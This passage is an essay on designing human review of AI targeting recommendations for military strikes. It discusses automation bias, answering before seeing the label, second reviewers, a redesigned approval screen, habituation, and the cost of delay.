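Written explanations can make review worse. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites research in which people believed long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, in the hope that people will reject good advice less often without an equal increase in how often they accept bad advice. That might suit a shopping assistant, but it is alarming for a targeting screen. An officer who doubts a "launcher" label may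 have noticed that the object is a ladder, and the software would respond with arguments that it is a launcher.

Effort partly explains these results. Raees and Papangelis point out that people weigh the work of checking against its benefit, and rely on AI less blindly when a mistake would hurt them more. Explanations are therefore most likely to help when they make checking quick and the user has a strong reason to check. A box around the supposed launch tubes is quicker to check than a paragraph about why the truck is suspicious. In the Israeli experiments, source data reduced the aversion to software, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether it helped anyone catch a wrong label.

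### A second reviewer

A second person can catch what the first one missed if the two do not make the same mistakes. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the measures that improved appropriate reliance, based on two studies. This evidence is encouraging but limited, and 20 of the 22 studies in their review used novices.

Adding a second reviewer could stop many good strikes. Suppose one reviewer catches half of the wrong recommendations and rejects 4% of the right ones. If a second, equally skilled reviewer works independently and either can stop a strike, together they catch 75% of the wrong recommendations and reject almost 8% of the right ones. If 950 of 1,000 recommendations are right, the second reviewer stops 12 or 13 more bad strikes and about 36 more good ones.

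Real reviewers are unlikely to be that independent. In the diabetes experiment, people's first answers were right 71% of the time on questions the AI got right, but only 42% of the time on questions it got wrong. People and the AI tended to struggle with the same cases, even before either could influence the other. Having a reviewer look at a different image could therefore improve review more than having a different person look at the same one.

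### What military writers propose

The fullest recent proposal from within the US military is in *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff 2026), published by the Army War College. Pfaff, a retired colonel, distinguishes software that identifies objects from software that proposes plans or predicts what an enemy will do. Someone can check a "tank" label against the image, so a good record is a reasonable basis for trusting software that identifies objects. Because nobody can check in advance whether a plan will work, Pfaff wants the military to judge the whole arrangement of people, software and data by how well it fits the environment it operates in.

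Several of the recommendations concern the screen, which should make uncertainty visible without overwhelming the user. Staff should compare competing hypotheses, including the null hypothesis, which for the truck might be that it is an ordinary truck. They would score each hypothesis by how much of the evidence it explains, leaves out or contradicts, and repeat the scoring as new information arrives. Designers should also mark the points at which a person has to decide.

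These proposals are sensible, but Pfaff did not test them in an experiment. Scoring hypotheses against evidence also resembles Heuer's table, which had mixed results with intelligence analysts.

A more doubtful proposal is to measure "cognitive resonance", a term Pfaff takes from other researchers for how closely a system's recommendations match the preferences and expectations of the person deciding. A program could score well by matching what officers already believed. Pfaff warns elsewhere in the study that trust based on users' own experience can reinforce their biases, and resonance seems open to the same objection. Relative self-reliance, measured on targets whose identity the organisers know, would be a safer standard because officers score well on it by being right when the software is wrong.

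### One approval screen, redesigned

Suppose an officer must confirm what a truck beside a warehouse is before the record goes any further. The current screen shows a box around the truck, the label "mobile rocket launcher" and a score of 85%, and the officer can approve this identification with one click.

The new screen opens with the unmarked picture. The officer types what the vehicle is and marks the feature that identifies it. There is no timer, so an officer who immediately recognises the vehicle can move on.

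The label then appears beside the officer's answer, with outlines around the parts that the software classified as launch tubes. Instead of "85%", the screen shows a test record: "In tests on similar pictures, 17 of 20 vehicles with this label were launchers." The rate is the same, but the officer can see where it came from and that three of the vehicles were something else.

Two rows below the picture cover the two possible labels, "launcher" and "ordinary lorry". Each row lists the evidence for and against that label, with its source and date. Items from the same database appear together so the officer does not count one old record twice. The grain deliveries appear here rather than behind a tab.

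If the officer's answer differs from the label, or if the newest independent evidence is too old, the screen prompts the officer to say what new evidence would settle the identification and includes an option to request it. Otherwise the prompt does not appear. The officer can then approve the identification, reject it or send it back, and each choice takes the same number of clicks.

A second officer reviews every disagreement and a random sample of the rest. This officer also starts with the unmarked picture and does not see the first officer's answer.

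| Change | Closest evidence | Published tests on strike decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing the label | Forcing reduced reliance on wrong advice in Buçinca and colleagues, but the result pools three designs | None comparing it with label first |
| Outlines around what the software detected | People overlooked a similar clue in the meal experiment | None |
| Test record as the confidence score | Scores helped in Chen and colleagues but not in the meal experiment | None |
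| Evidence rows with sources and dates | A graphical layout reduced bias among naval trainee analysts | Source data only, in simulated strikes by Israeli personnel |
| A question when answers differ | No significant gain in accuracy in Chen and colleagues | None |
| Equal effort to approve or reject | Studies of defaults, mostly with consumers | None |
| Independent second officer | Two studies in Raees and Papangelis | None |

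The screen has no compulsory wait, because a timer can run out even when the page is empty. It also has no written argument for the label, because a fluent argument could persuade the officer without giving them anything to check.

Some of these changes could work against each other. For example, an officer who has committed to "launcher" in writing may read the evidence rows less fairly. A trial would therefore need to test the complete screen and also remove features one at a time.

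### Will officers learn to click through it?

The effects of these interfaces might fade with use, because people pay less attention to warnings they see often. The meal experiment took 15 minutes on average and the essay experiment about an hour, so neither could show what people do in their third month.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts and extra checks, to keep drivers attentive while the car steered itself. According to Kahn and colleagues, videos of users indicated that the instructions were easy to ignore. It was unclear whether the changes worked, and regulators opened a new investigation four months later.

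Typing an answer is harder to do without thinking than dismissing an alert, but it can also become a habit. If 90% of the vehicles that reach the officer are launchers, an officer who always types "launcher" without looking will be right 90% of the time. Mixing in an equal number of pictures of vehicles that the software labelled as ordinary would reduce this to 45%, if those labels are right. The extra vehicles would have no strike record attached, so nobody could attack one by mistake, as might happen with a planted false target. The officer might also spot a launcher that the software had missed.

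This would double the number of pictures to identify, so a unit might do it only for part of each shift. The unit could also use the answers to check whether the step still worked, and should change or remove it if officers' first answers became no better than guesses after a few months.

Varying a screen's appearance might also help, since this slowed habituation to security warnings. But Kahn and colleagues, who studied accidents involving Airbus and Boeing aircraft, recommend consistent design because even trained pilots can misread automation that behaves unexpectedly. Varying the images would therefore be safer than moving the buttons.

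### Does friction cost lives when the threat is real?

Delays during review can do harm. Pfaff writes that the side that completes the targeting cycle faster has the advantage, and that a target found at short notice may move out of range or take cover while staff sort out priorities. If a truck is a launcher preparing to fire, the time an officer spends typing carefully does not help the people it is about to hit.

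Some experimental evidence supports this objection. Su and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which early access to an AI model improved people's critical thinking when time was short, but could impair it when they had enough time. Making people answer before they see the AI's output could therefore improve decisions about a warehouse, when there is time to think, but worsen decisions about a launcher, when there is little.

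Rejecting good advice does harm even when nobody is in a hurry. If the rates from the meal experiment applied to 1,000 strike recommendations, 950 of them correct, forcing would stop about 8 more wrong strikes but also about 48 correct ones. It would then be worthwhile only if carrying out a wrong strike were at least six times as bad as losing a correct one. This comparison is very rough, because the meal task had ten options and the increase in rejected good advice could be due to chance, but nobody has better figures for targeting.

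How much a lost strike matters depends on the target. If an officer wrongly sends back a weapons depot, staff can get another picture and strike it the next day, but they might not get another chance at a launcher. Delay also matters less for buildings. If the first answer took 40 seconds, 1,000 targets would need about 11 extra hours of work, which a second officer could share.

The full sequence therefore suits fixed targets and anything that staff can keep watching. For a launcher about to fire, the screen could immediately show the label, the live picture, the test record and the date of the newest independent evidence, and the unit could skip the typing and the second officer. Busy staff might then call ordinary targets urgent to get the shorter version. To discourage this, the unit could record who declared each target urgent and why, then check how many of those targets were still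 in the same place an hour later.
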